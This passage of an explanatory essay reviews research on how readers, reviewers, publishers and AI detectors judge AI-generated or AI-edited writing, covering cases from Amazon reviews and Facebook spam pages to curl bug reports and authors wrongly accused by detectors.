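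The 36 real accusations rested on very uneven evidence:

| What the reviewer pointed to | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| Nothing | 7 |
| Shallow content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd generated pictures | 4 |
| An author who seemed not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A change from the author's usual style | 1 |

Only seven reviews, those about AI output or a missing author, cited evidence of how the book was made. Most of the others described a disappointing book. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being AI-generated. All six accusations in the computer security category were aimed at guides to CompTIA certification exams, which follow a published list of objectives and are formulaic whoever writes them. One reviewer of a security guide offered three explanations for its prose: "either AI slop,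 poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

The study can't show that AI books are worse, because it covers only accusations of AI use in low-star reviews. It leaves out any reader who suspected AI but enjoyed the book.

Dibia also found no sign that the accusations hurt a book's sales rank. The accused books had a median rank of 5.5 in their categories, compared with 7.0 for the rest. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* kept an average of 4.1 stars over 4,603 reviews, although half of the 18 critical reviews in the sample said AI wrote it. But every book in the study was a bestseller when Dibia collected the reviews, so any book whose sales the accusations had already ruined would have been left out.

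### Places where AI content was mostly junk

Looking AI-made is a more reliable sign of poor quality where people post AI content in bulk for money. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. It classed a page as spam if it posted low-effort content at high frequency and either used clickbait to send people to outside websites or had suspicious follower growth. Scam pages stole accounts, lied about who ran them or sold products that didn't exist. A third group posted many unlabelled AI images without clear signs of manipulation.

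Fifty of the pages had changed their names, often from one on an unrelated subject. One page, with about 9,400 followers, had belonged to a touring rock band. At the end of December 2023 it became "Life Nature", started posting AI images and gained some 300,000 followers in about a week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the page. Another page posted a picture of Jesus as a crab with the caption "Made it with my own hands!", which drew 209,000 reactions.

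DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that posted AI images, so their study can't be used to estimate what share of all AI images on Facebook comes from spammers. But it shows what users were likely to get from such pages, which Facebook recommended even to people who didn't follow them.

*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced a newer operation that posts news. Its 340 pages, run mostly from Vietnam, had published 355,296 posts since 2025 to draw readers to websites full of advertising. The researchers checked 5,894 posts on the pages aimed at Canadians and found 54% false or unsupported. Typically, a post attached an invented quotation or statistic to a real topic. The network also reused the same story for politicians from opposing parties. A reader who skips these pages will miss some accurate posts, but newspapers report the same news better.

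Self-published novels are a less extreme case. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the books to sales records. They counted a book as having substantial AI text if the detector attributed more than 25% of it to AI. None of the books included a statement on whether AI had helped to write them.

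| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none, and its chance of reaching the top 5% was a little under 3%, against about 6%. The difference is real but far too small to justify treating every AI novel as worthless, and one of them sold 80,431 copies. The share of sales going to books with substantial AI text grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because there were many more such books.

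Sales don't always show what readers liked, but a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, found lower ratings as well as weaker sales for books whose previews a detector flagged as AI-written. Both studies probably miss some of the best AI text. In an experiment that Dibia cites, leading detectors caught 97% of literary prose straight from a chatbot, but only 3% of the output of a model with extra training on one author's books. If skilful AI novels pass as human, the gap in the table partly reflects how carefully people used AI.

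### The bug reports that improved

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that a vast number of devices use. Anyone can report vulnerabilities in it, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, and from 2019 the project paid for genuine ones. In July 2025, Stenberg complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% had described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people read each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. At those rates, finding one genuine vulnerability took between 30 and 240 hours, and some of the people doing the work had only about three hours a week for curl.

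Rejecting reports with visible signs of AI would have removed only a fifth of the total. Roughly another 75% were neither obvious AI slop nor real vulnerabilities. Some of these were bad reports that Stenberg called "human slop", and they wasted just as much time. The team couldn't immediately attribute them to AI, though it often suspected AI anyway.

The same tools were also finding real flaws. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, two of six reports in one week of December 2025 were plain AI slop, but AI-powered tools had found all three confirmed vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports by the end of January 2026, when the project stopped paying for bug reports.

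The project had tried milder measures first. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg added a form requiring people to declare any use of AI. Three or four people admitted using it, and after that nobody did. Banned users could open new accounts.

Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the AI boom. Almost all the reports still showed signs of AI in their wording, but they were now "mostly very high quality". Maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend.

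AI use in a curl report was therefore as easy to recognise as before, but in less than a year it had stopped meaning that the report was junk. Stenberg doesn't establish why in his posts. Ending the payments removed the reason to send in random chatbot answers, and the AI tools got better at finding flaws. Better tools probably explain most of the rise in good reports, since losing the reward would not by itself make anyone better at finding bugs. The improvement may not extend to every project. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that Google paused its own open-source reward scheme over automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

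In a test in November 2026, Anthropic scanned curl's code with its own AI system and sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg and the other maintainers checked one by one. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. One had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but far too long, with too many bugs classified as vulnerabilities. Rejecting the reports for being wordy would have meant missing 41 real problems, though most were minor ones that no user had run into.

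### What people like when nobody names the author

Experiments with poems and pictures are the hardest test of the second inference, because participants aren't told which works AI made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed one such experiment, which Porter and Machery (2024) reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. In the relevant part, 230 people read ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. Participants rated each poem from 1 to 7 and then guessed whether a person or AI had written it.

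Readers rated the quality of the AI poems 5.30 on average, and the human poems 4.18. They also guessed that 61% of the AI poems were written by humans, compared with 55% of the human poems.

Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI poems simpler and easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. If so, the ratings partly measured how easy a poem was to read. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected more bluntly in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The ratings don't refute Davis, since many people may enjoy bad verse, but they do show that when ordinary readers saw poems by Chaucer and a chatbot without names, they liked the chatbot's more. Raters also preferred AI writing in *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, where 21 people compared human and AI titles for 50 medical papers and chose the AI title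 61.8% of the time.

Chen and colleagues focused on how liking a poem affects the guess about its author. Each extra point a participant gave a poem raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points, and the effect was equally strong for AI and human poems.

The same thing happened with pictures, on a much larger scale. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers to sort 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and then name a favourite. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 9,152 people. Participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while people with a different favourite judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Yet AI had made 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than its 52% share of the pictures.

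Even people who said they loathed AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, and 80% of those who did thought a person had made it. They could finish the test with their low opinion of AI art unchanged, much as the commenter on Mills's post described for AI writing.

These were unusually good AI pictures. People who make AI art had submitted them, and the organiser had removed any with garbled text or malformed hands. The result shows that being AI-made doesn't make a picture poor, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the average AI picture in a Facebook feed.

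### What a label does to the same words

Researchers show people the same work with different labels to test how much believing that it is AI-made affects their ratings. Any difference in the ratings must then come from what people believe about its source.

Porter and Machery did this with their other 466 participants, telling some that named poets had written all ten poems and others that an AI program had. Chen and colleagues calculate that the human label raised the rating for how good a poem was by 0.81 points. According to Nature Asia, participants given the AI label gave lower ratings on 13 of 14 qualities, whoever had written the poem. Part of the 0.81 points may come from the prestige of famous poets rather than from human authorship. But the participants who were told nothing showed a similar gap, rating poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed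 to be AI-made. That gap doesn't prove that suspicion lowered their ratings, since people who dislike a poem are also more likely to think AI wrote it.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found a much weaker effect with short stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude or to no one. The analysis covers 254 people who remembered the label and understood the story. They rated how creative, original and enjoyable it was and how likely they were to recommend it, and guessed how long it had taken to write.

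| Author line | Average rating (1 to 7) | Typical guess at the writing time |
|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The rating differences were small enough to be chance, and the stories without an author did worst. But with about 80 people per label, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points for the AI label to a bonus of about 0.2. They do make a penalty as large as the one in the poetry experiment unlikely for a story by an unknown writer.

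People with an unfavourable view of AI were more willing to recommend the story under J. Taylor's name than under Claude's, but people with a favourable view showed no such preference. Another 43 people could not recall the author line minutes after reading it, so a label may have less effect on casual readers than on participants in an experiment.

Believing that AI wrote a story can lower its rating even when the words are identical. One possible reason is the link between effort and quality described at the start. People who guessed a longer writing time enjoyed the story more, including those who knew that Claude wrote it. But Todasco and Cesare didn't vary the effort, so people may have guessed a longer time because they enjoyed the story.

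Readers also interpret a text differently when they trust its author. They reread a strange line by Eliot because they presume he meant something by it, but under an AI label the same line looks like a malfunction. And some writing depends on being someone's experience. If a chatbot wrote "My father's coat still hangs by the door," there is no coat or father, so the reader has a reason to be less moved than if a person had confessed the same thing in the same words.

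The label can affect the author's reputation too. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Schilke and Reimann report that the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology but didn't disappear, and that it didn't matter whether the disclosure was voluntary. They explain the loss by legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as not quite the proper way to do the work. Trust fell even more when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it.

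These experiments measured trust in a person, so they don't show that people would find the same work worse. But they matter for the second inference, because readers often can't judge a piece separately from its author. Readers can judge a poem from its text, but most can't check the claims in a news report on a flood, so they have to rely on whoever wrote it. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* recounts two experiments in which people believed news less when told that generative AI had written it. That caution is reasonable for an unfamiliar source, given how often the Facebook network attached invented quotations to real events. Marking down a poem one has just enjoyed because of an AI label is harder to defend.

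In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several AI models reviewed research papers accompanied by different statements about the role of AI. Every model gave lower ratings when the statement named an AI as the author, but disclosed help with the writing made no reliable difference. The models had no wasted time to resent or human connection to miss, so they may simply have learned from human writing that an AI author is a bad sign.

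## What happens to work that a person wrote and AI edited?

The poetry and story experiments credited each piece either to a person or to AI, but a lot of writing comes from both. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About two thirds of the messages about writing asked the chatbot to work on the user's own text, for instance by editing or translating it, rather than write something new.

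### From a corrected comma to a rewritten draft

AI help ranges from fixing a typo to writing a whole draft that a person then reworks. The table shows the typical case for each kind.

| What AI did | Who supplied the ideas and facts | Who supplied the wording | Signs likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | The writer | The writer | Almost none |
| Translated the text | The writer | AI, following the writer's sentences | Some style markers, among specific names and events |
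| Polished or paraphrased it | The writer | Both | Style markers, sometimes many |
| Drafted it from the writer's long notes or dictation | Mostly the writer | Mostly AI, then the writer's revisions | Style markers and AI's way of organising a text |
| Drafted it from a short prompt, after which a person rewrote it | Mostly AI | Both | Few style markers if the person was thorough, but often general content |

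AI can add a new claim to a text while polishing it, and someone who rewrites an AI draft may replace its facts as well as its words.

Thai and colleagues applied nine ready-made commands from Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, to 197 human-written texts and measured how much each result differed from the original. "Fix any mistakes" changed the texts least, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" changed them most.

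AI editing also leaves different traces from AI generation. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three language models edit 1,000 human texts according to 31 instructions, then compared the results with wholly AI-generated texts on 14 measures of style. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, with words used more evenly. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than their originals, with words used a little less evenly. Editing most clearly lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, compared with words like "the" and "of".

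A simple classifier using these measures scored 0.98 at separating edited texts from generated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.80 at separating edited texts from human ones, so on these measures AI-edited text stays fairly close to the person's original. Other software that Shan and colleagues tested detected the editing much more reliably, at 0.97, which means that editing does leave traces, but different ones from those a reader learns from fully generated articles.

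### A careful text with signs and an empty one without

Polishing can add style markers to a text that deserves attention. Suppose a beekeeper who is still learning English writes:

> I weighed my twelve hives each Sunday from March to June. The four hives beside the clover gained about 9 kilos more than the others. But two of them swarmed in May and half of the bees left, so from May the numbers are not good for comparing.

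The beekeeper asks a chatbot to make this sound more professional and gets:

> Between March and June, I conducted weekly weigh-ins of twelve hives, revealing a striking pattern: the four hives nestled beside the clover gained approximately 9 kilos more than the others. However, two of these colonies swarmed in May, highlighting the importance of interpreting later figures with caution.

The polished version keeps the measurements and the warning, but a reader who stops at "nestled" or dismisses "highlighting the importance" as padding will miss them. The polishing also did some damage by dropping the reason for the warning, which was that half of the bees had gone.

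A light human edit can do the opposite for a text with nothing in it. Suppose someone asks for a post about time management and gets:

> Managing your time isn't just about productivity — it's about unlocking a more balanced, intentional and fulfilling life. By embracing simple routines, you can foster lasting change.

A minute of editing produces:

> Managing your time can make life calmer. Pick a few simple routines and stick to them. I wish I'd started years ago.

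The post no longer has the dash, the contrast, the list of three or the word "foster". It still doesn't name any routines, and its last sentence may not be true. A reader who judged only by style markers would skip the beekeeper's text and read this post to the end.

Software that measures AI wording reacts in the same direction. When experts edited a set of AI-written answers, the score from Thai and colleagues' program fell for 88.9% of them. The lower scores are correct, since the program estimates how much of the wording comes from AI, not whether the text is worth reading.

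### How often detectors flag polished text

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, took 300 texts that people had written before chatbots were common and had five language models polish them to different degrees. They discarded versions whose meaning had drifted too far and ran twelve AI detectors on the remaining 14,713. The lightest polishing changed very little. In one diary entry, GPT-4o mainly added commas, capitalised "wednesday" and put asterisks around film titles.

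| Polishing of a human text | AI detector | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | GLTR | 6.8% |
| 1% of the words | GLTR | 26.9% |
| "Extremely minor", by GPT-4o | GLTR | 40.9% |
| "Minor", by GPT-4o | GLTR | 42.8% |
| "Minor" | RoBERTa-large | 47.7% |
| "Major" | RoBERTa-large | 52.0% |
| 1% of the words | Fast-DetectGPT | 10.1% |
| 75% of the words | Fast-DetectGPT | 9.6% |
| "Extremely minor", by Llama 2 | ZeroGPT | 32.3% |
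| "Extremely minor", by Llama 2 | Pangram | 42.6% |
| "Extremely minor", by Llama 2 | GPTZero | 64.7% |

GLTR flagged many more texts after minimal AI polishing than after none, but further polishing made little difference. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about as many texts with 1% of the words changed as with 75%. Users could therefore learn little from these detectors about whether AI had corrected a text or rewritten it.

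The last three rows are for commercial products, which matter more because people pay to use them. These rows probably show close to the worst case, since Llama 2 was an old model by then. On average, the detectors flagged 45% of texts with extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, compared with 25 to 32% for the newer models.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the label "AI" means. AI did edit every polished text, but a teacher or editor who takes the flag to mean "AI wrote this" will be wrong about the diary entry.

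In August 2026, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reported that detectors still flagged many research abstracts that AI had only lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The older abstracts are the better test, because no chatbot could have helped write the originals. When the researchers put fully AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to disguise it, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. An honest author who has AI tidy an abstract is thus far more likely to be flagged than someone who generates the whole abstract and disguises it.

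General-purpose chatbots sometimes judge better. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o recognised 99.2% of unpolished human articles as human. On articles that Llama 3 had polished, GPT-4o's accuracy was 95.3% at the 10% setting and 87.0% at 25%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by almost half on articles polished by Llama 3.

### Measuring how much AI changed

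Newer programs try to estimate how much AI has edited a text, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. To build theirs, Thai and colleagues had language models edit human texts according to 303 different instructions, measured how far each edit had moved the text from its original, and trained a model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. Its score runs from 0 for no AI editing towards 1 for heavy editing. The model correctly sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated 90.2% of the time, against 73.0% for Pangram's existing detector. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram.

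According to The Decoder, Pangram later released version 3.0, which sorts text into four categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, and counts spelling and grammar fixes as light AI assistance.

A single score still hides something, because light changes everywhere can add up to the same total as heavy changes in one place. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate the two:

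*S* = *Q* × *M*

Here *Q* is the share of words that AI editing affected, *M* is the average strength of those edits, and *S* is the overall amount of AI editing. If AI adjusted 80% of an essay's words with an average strength of 0.25, *S* is 0.2. If it rewrote a quarter of the essay at a strength of 0.8, *S* is also 0.2. A teacher might accept the first and object to the second, especially if the rewritten quarter contains the argument.

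Their program can also ignore human edits. In 86 sets of drafts, the average score was 0.011 both before and after a person revised the text, while AI-edited versions averaged 0.594. But *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that the scores of several statistical detectors rose when human editors worked on papers by non-native writers, and rose more after heavier editing. Those detectors, including GLTR, had already classified more than 99% of the unedited papers as AI-made.

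None of these scores shows who had the ideas. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) comes closer by sorting texts into four classes based on who created them and who edited them. It uses a text's logical structure as evidence of the creator and the style of small passages as evidence of the editor.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) proposes a direct measure, based on information theory. Suppose a language model needs 1,000 bits to encode a finished article from scratch, but only 250 bits if it already has the notes that the writer gave to the chatbot. The notes account for the other 750 bits, so the human share is

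(1,000 − 250) / 1,000 = 75%.

If the writer had typed only "write a post about time management", the prompt would have saved few bits and the human share would have been small. The measure reflects the amount of information rather than its quality, so long, dull notes can result in a high human share.

*Articles of Faith* (Avis, 2026) recounts two cases from November 2026 that show why the distinction matters. Two young French converts in Utah used ChatGPT and Google Translate to turn years of their journals into an English memoir. Podcast hosts said a detector had rated it 86% AI, and a university store withdrew the book. In Australia, Pangram rated a politician's 177-word tribute to the television personality Molly Meldrum 100% AI. Her party confirmed that it used AI for research and drafting, and said a staff member had checked the text and added Meldrum's years on a television show, which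 the draft had missed.

The scores are close, but the memoir came from the writers' own lives and the tribute started as an AI draft. Critics of the memoir also pointed to a doubtful scripture quotation and some wrong attributions. Those errors are better grounds for complaint than the 86% score, and they would be faults even in a book translated without AI.

### What readers assume when they see "AI-generated"

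Readers usually don't learn how much of a text AI wrote, and they tend to assume it wrote all of it. The best evidence comes from Altay and Gilardi (2024), *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 news headlines for accuracy or for how willing they would be to share them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false. It lowered ratings about as much for human-written headlines as for AI-written ones. A label saying that the headline was false lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

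The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what participants thought the label meant. Some got no explanation of the label, and others got one of three definitions. The table compares their ratings of labelled AI headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6, with those of people who saw the headlines without a label.

| What participants learned about the label | Effect on ratings |
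|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 points lower |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No reliable difference |
| A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No reliable difference |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | 0.08 points lower |

People given no explanation reacted like people who believed AI had done everything. The penalty disappeared even when AI had written the first draft, as long as a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources. The effects are small, and the experiment can't show whether participants minded more that AI chose the topic or that it wrote the text. The experiment also dates from March 2024. Altay and Gilardi expected reactions to change if people came to associate AI mainly with misleading content, and "slop" has since become an everyday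 word.

A more recent experiment found that partial AI use can also lower readers' trust in a writer, depending on the kind of text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan read short texts, such as an apology, a news report and a passage from a novel, and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0 to 100%, highlighted the sentences it had supposedly generated or edited, and asked for new ratings. Trust fell as the stated share rose, and it fell furthest for letters and emails to friends. One participant doubted an apology when told the share was 10%, because using AI "even just a little" made it seem insincere.

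Many participants accepted AI help, though. The most common kind of comment, in 183 of 929 explanations, was that AI had played a suitable supporting role, and 125 of those were about texts with a stated AI share below 50%. Complaints about laziness came mostly from participants who were told the share was 50% or more. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

AI had actually written all the texts, with only minor human proofreading. Yet 132 comments called the style mechanical or unnatural after the disclosure. One participant who was told that a report was 0% AI praised its author as intelligent and sincere. The experiment probably exaggerates the drop, because asking people to rate the same text again right after a disclosure encourages them to change their answer. But it shows that people can find signs of AI in whichever sentences someone has highlighted.

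### Is editing help legitimate?

Some readers object to any AI wording. Graham's complaint about signed emails and Mills's rule of stopping at the first sign of AI both apply even to text that AI only polished, because neither depends on who had the idea. Other readers would rather see the prompt than the result. This makes sense when a person typed three lines and AI stretched them to eight paragraphs, since the three lines contain everything the person had to say. It makes less sense for Budd, whose "prompt" is a long, rambling dictation followed by dozens of corrections, which few readers would prefer to the article.

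Defenders of AI editing point to people who find it hard to write polished English. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gives the example of a non-native speaker who uses AI to translate or refine a manuscript reporting original research. Judging the paper by its phrasing would penalise the author for something other than the research. A similar argument applies to dyslexic writers such as Budd and to people who can't afford an editor. Readers have not objected to human editors, and journals that recommend professional language services already accept outside help in principle.

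AI editing can make detectors less likely to mistake a non-native English speaker's writing for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an early experiment with essays from an English exam for foreign students. After ChatGPT made the word choice sound more native, detectors misjudged far fewer of the essays as AI-made.

A stronger objection to AI help is that it changes what readers understand, even when the writer approves every word. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tests this. About 1,500 people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political question. AI then wrote another from their answers, and they edited it until it reflected their view. Some 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing how each was written. The two versions gave readers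 systematically different impressions of the same writers and their opinions. A human editor can distort a writer's meaning too, but usually works with one writer at a time, while a chatbot may push millions of people towards the same tone.

This objection applies more strongly to opinions, apologies and memoirs than to a report on hive weights, where the reader mostly wants the numbers. Reviewers of research seem to care less about it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited AI-written and human-written abstracts. How much they changed depended on their experience and whether they knew the source, but these differences didn't systematically affect whether reviewers accepted the abstracts.

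*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers think disclosing AI use is necessary more often than writers do. Both see more need for it when the writer adopts AI's words directly or when AI's contribution would be hard to replace. When the writer used AI without much deliberate purpose, readers see more need for disclosure and writers see less. Writers also have a selfish reason not to disclose, since admitting AI use tends to make readers trust them less. A precise statement, such as "AI corrected my English", at least avoids the assumption of full automation that Altay and Gilardi found.

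### Where English Wikipedia drew the line

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that the results often break the encyclopedia's core content rules. The two exceptions allow contributors to use AI to copyedit their own writing and to use machine translation for articles from Wikipedias in other languages.

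Suppose the beekeeper now wants to add a paragraph about clover honey to Wikipedia, using published sources:

- If the beekeeper writes the paragraph and AI fixes the grammar, the rule allows it.
- If AI turns the paragraph into the "nestled" version, that is rewriting, and the rule forbids it, although every fact is the beekeeper's.
- If AI drafts the paragraph and the beekeeper checks each fact and rewrites most sentences, the starting point still breaks the rule.
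- If the beekeeper translates an article on clover honey from the Polish Wikipedia by machine, the rule allows it. A machine translation of private notes in Polish doesn't fit that exception.

The rule is stricter than Altay and Gilardi's participants, who didn't mind an AI first draft. An encyclopedia has good reason to be stricter, because each sentence has to match its source and a model's rewrite can change the meaning without anyone noticing, as when polishing removed the bees from the beekeeper's text.

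The rule is hard to apply because it concerns how someone wrote a passage, and other editors mostly see only the result. A paragraph with corrected commas looks like any other, and so may a heavily rewritten AI draft. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden data. Someone who had a chatbot correct their own paragraph could trigger the warning without breaking the rule, so other editors would still have to ask what the chatbot did.

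## Who is wrongly accused, and what does it cost them?

Some accusations of AI use cannot be true because the books predate chatbots capable of writing them. In 2024 an Amazon reviewer alleged that AI had generated most of a book from 2018, and in 2025 another complained that a book from 2019 "read like copied from ChatGPT". Victor Dibia collected these reviews for *Is This Book AI-Generated?* and concludes that some reviewers use "AI-generated" as shorthand for formulaic writing. Because the label could also be literally true, other shoppers can mistake a complaint about dull prose for a fact about the author.

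About 220 of the 863 critical reviews in Dibia's sample were of books from before 2023. Roughly 1% of those reviews alleged AI authorship, compared with about 5% for newer books. The 1% probably underestimates how often people wrongly make this allegation, because some reviews of the older books may date from before ChatGPT.

AI detectors also flag texts that AI cannot have written. According to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book, and one detector labeled a passage AI-generated with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, explains that many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, and that text from the model's training data scores as unusually predictable. *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* (Courquet-Lesaulnier,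 2026) mentions that someone put the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* through Pangram, the detector that publishers mostly use, and it classified 65% of the excerpt as AI-generated. The same effect may explain this result.

### Two writers who say they used no AI

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a prospective client a writing sample for a book proposal. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it, and hired someone else. The client confirmed to NPR that she had screened the sample, but said she chose the other writer for experience and fit. McGraw says she wrote the sample without AI and believes she lost the job because of the detectors, but only her word supports either claim.

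The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost far more in November 2026. A British publisher ran her debut, the romance *Wild Horse Country*, through Pangram and warned her agent, Sara O'Keefe, that it might contain AI-generated text. O'Keefe had asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and had checked parts of the book with two other detectors, which rated them human. Mertens showed O'Keefe 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe told colleagues in a letter, which Kathleen Schmidt reprinted on Substack, that the concerns had reached her at nine that morning. By the time she wrote the letter, she had dropped Mertens and suspended every deal. *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), published by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing tools, reports that the suspended deals included a two-book deal in Germany and offers in the Netherlands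 and Italy.

In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel. According to O'Keefe's letter, Mertens admits using Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools. Nobody disputes the detector result or the collapse of the deals, but no public evidence settles whether AI wrote any of the book.

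Pangram's maker says that it mistakes human text for AI in about one case in 24,000, according to The Atlantic, as quoted by Courquet-Lesaulnier. If publishers screened 24,000 human novels and 100 AI novels, and Pangram caught all the AI ones, about 100 of its 101 flags would be correct. But that rate applies to text written entirely without AI, and Pangram often flags human text that AI has only lightly edited. Grammar corrections alone may be too slight to explain the result for *Wild Horse Country*. Still, a writer who accepts more of a program's suggestions than they realize could honestly deny using AI and be flagged anyway.

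### What drafts can and can't prove

Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that drafts could never have cleared Mertens, replying to the many writers who were outraged that a score could outweigh 11 of them. Someone who submits a novel generated from one prompt has no drafts. But a stuck writer who gives a chatbot their notes and half a manuscript, then asks it to repair a plot hole or develop a better ending, has plenty of drafts, and the AI gives better help because of them. Friedman therefore sees no point in writers keeping a special record of how they work.

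Software that records the writing process has the same weakness. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese account of a WIRED article, names several programs that log an author's typing and revisions. Max Spero, who runs Pangram, points out that someone could retype a chatbot's text or have a program imitate the typing. Spero sells a rival way of checking, but he is right.

Drafts are still better evidence than Friedman's title suggests. They make it very unlikely that a novel was generated from a single prompt, and an agent can compare suspicious passages with the earliest version to see how they developed. A reliable date helps more, because ChatGPT can't have written a passage in a file from before November 2022.

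Drafts can also count against a writer. According to Friedman, the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien lost his Canadian publisher after it found evidence of AI use in early versions of his novel.

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million after his agents withdrew his crime novel in July 2026, even though he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about it. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) emphasises that nobody involved said AI had written the book. The agents said they could no longer substantiate what Falade had told them about AI use, and that parts of his account had changed. Falade denies using AI to write the book.

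### Whom do readers suspect?

Most suspicion of AI use never becomes public, so famous cases can't show which writers face the most of it. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) tested this by asking 940 American adults whether AI had written press releases attributed to fictional freelancers, each with a name and a photograph. People had written all of the press releases, but the researchers had given half of them rarer words and wordier sentences to make them look more like AI's work.

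| Freelancers compared | Share of judgments that AI wrote the text | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| White men and White women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Yes |
| White men and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | No |
| East Asian men and White men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Not after allowing for writing style |

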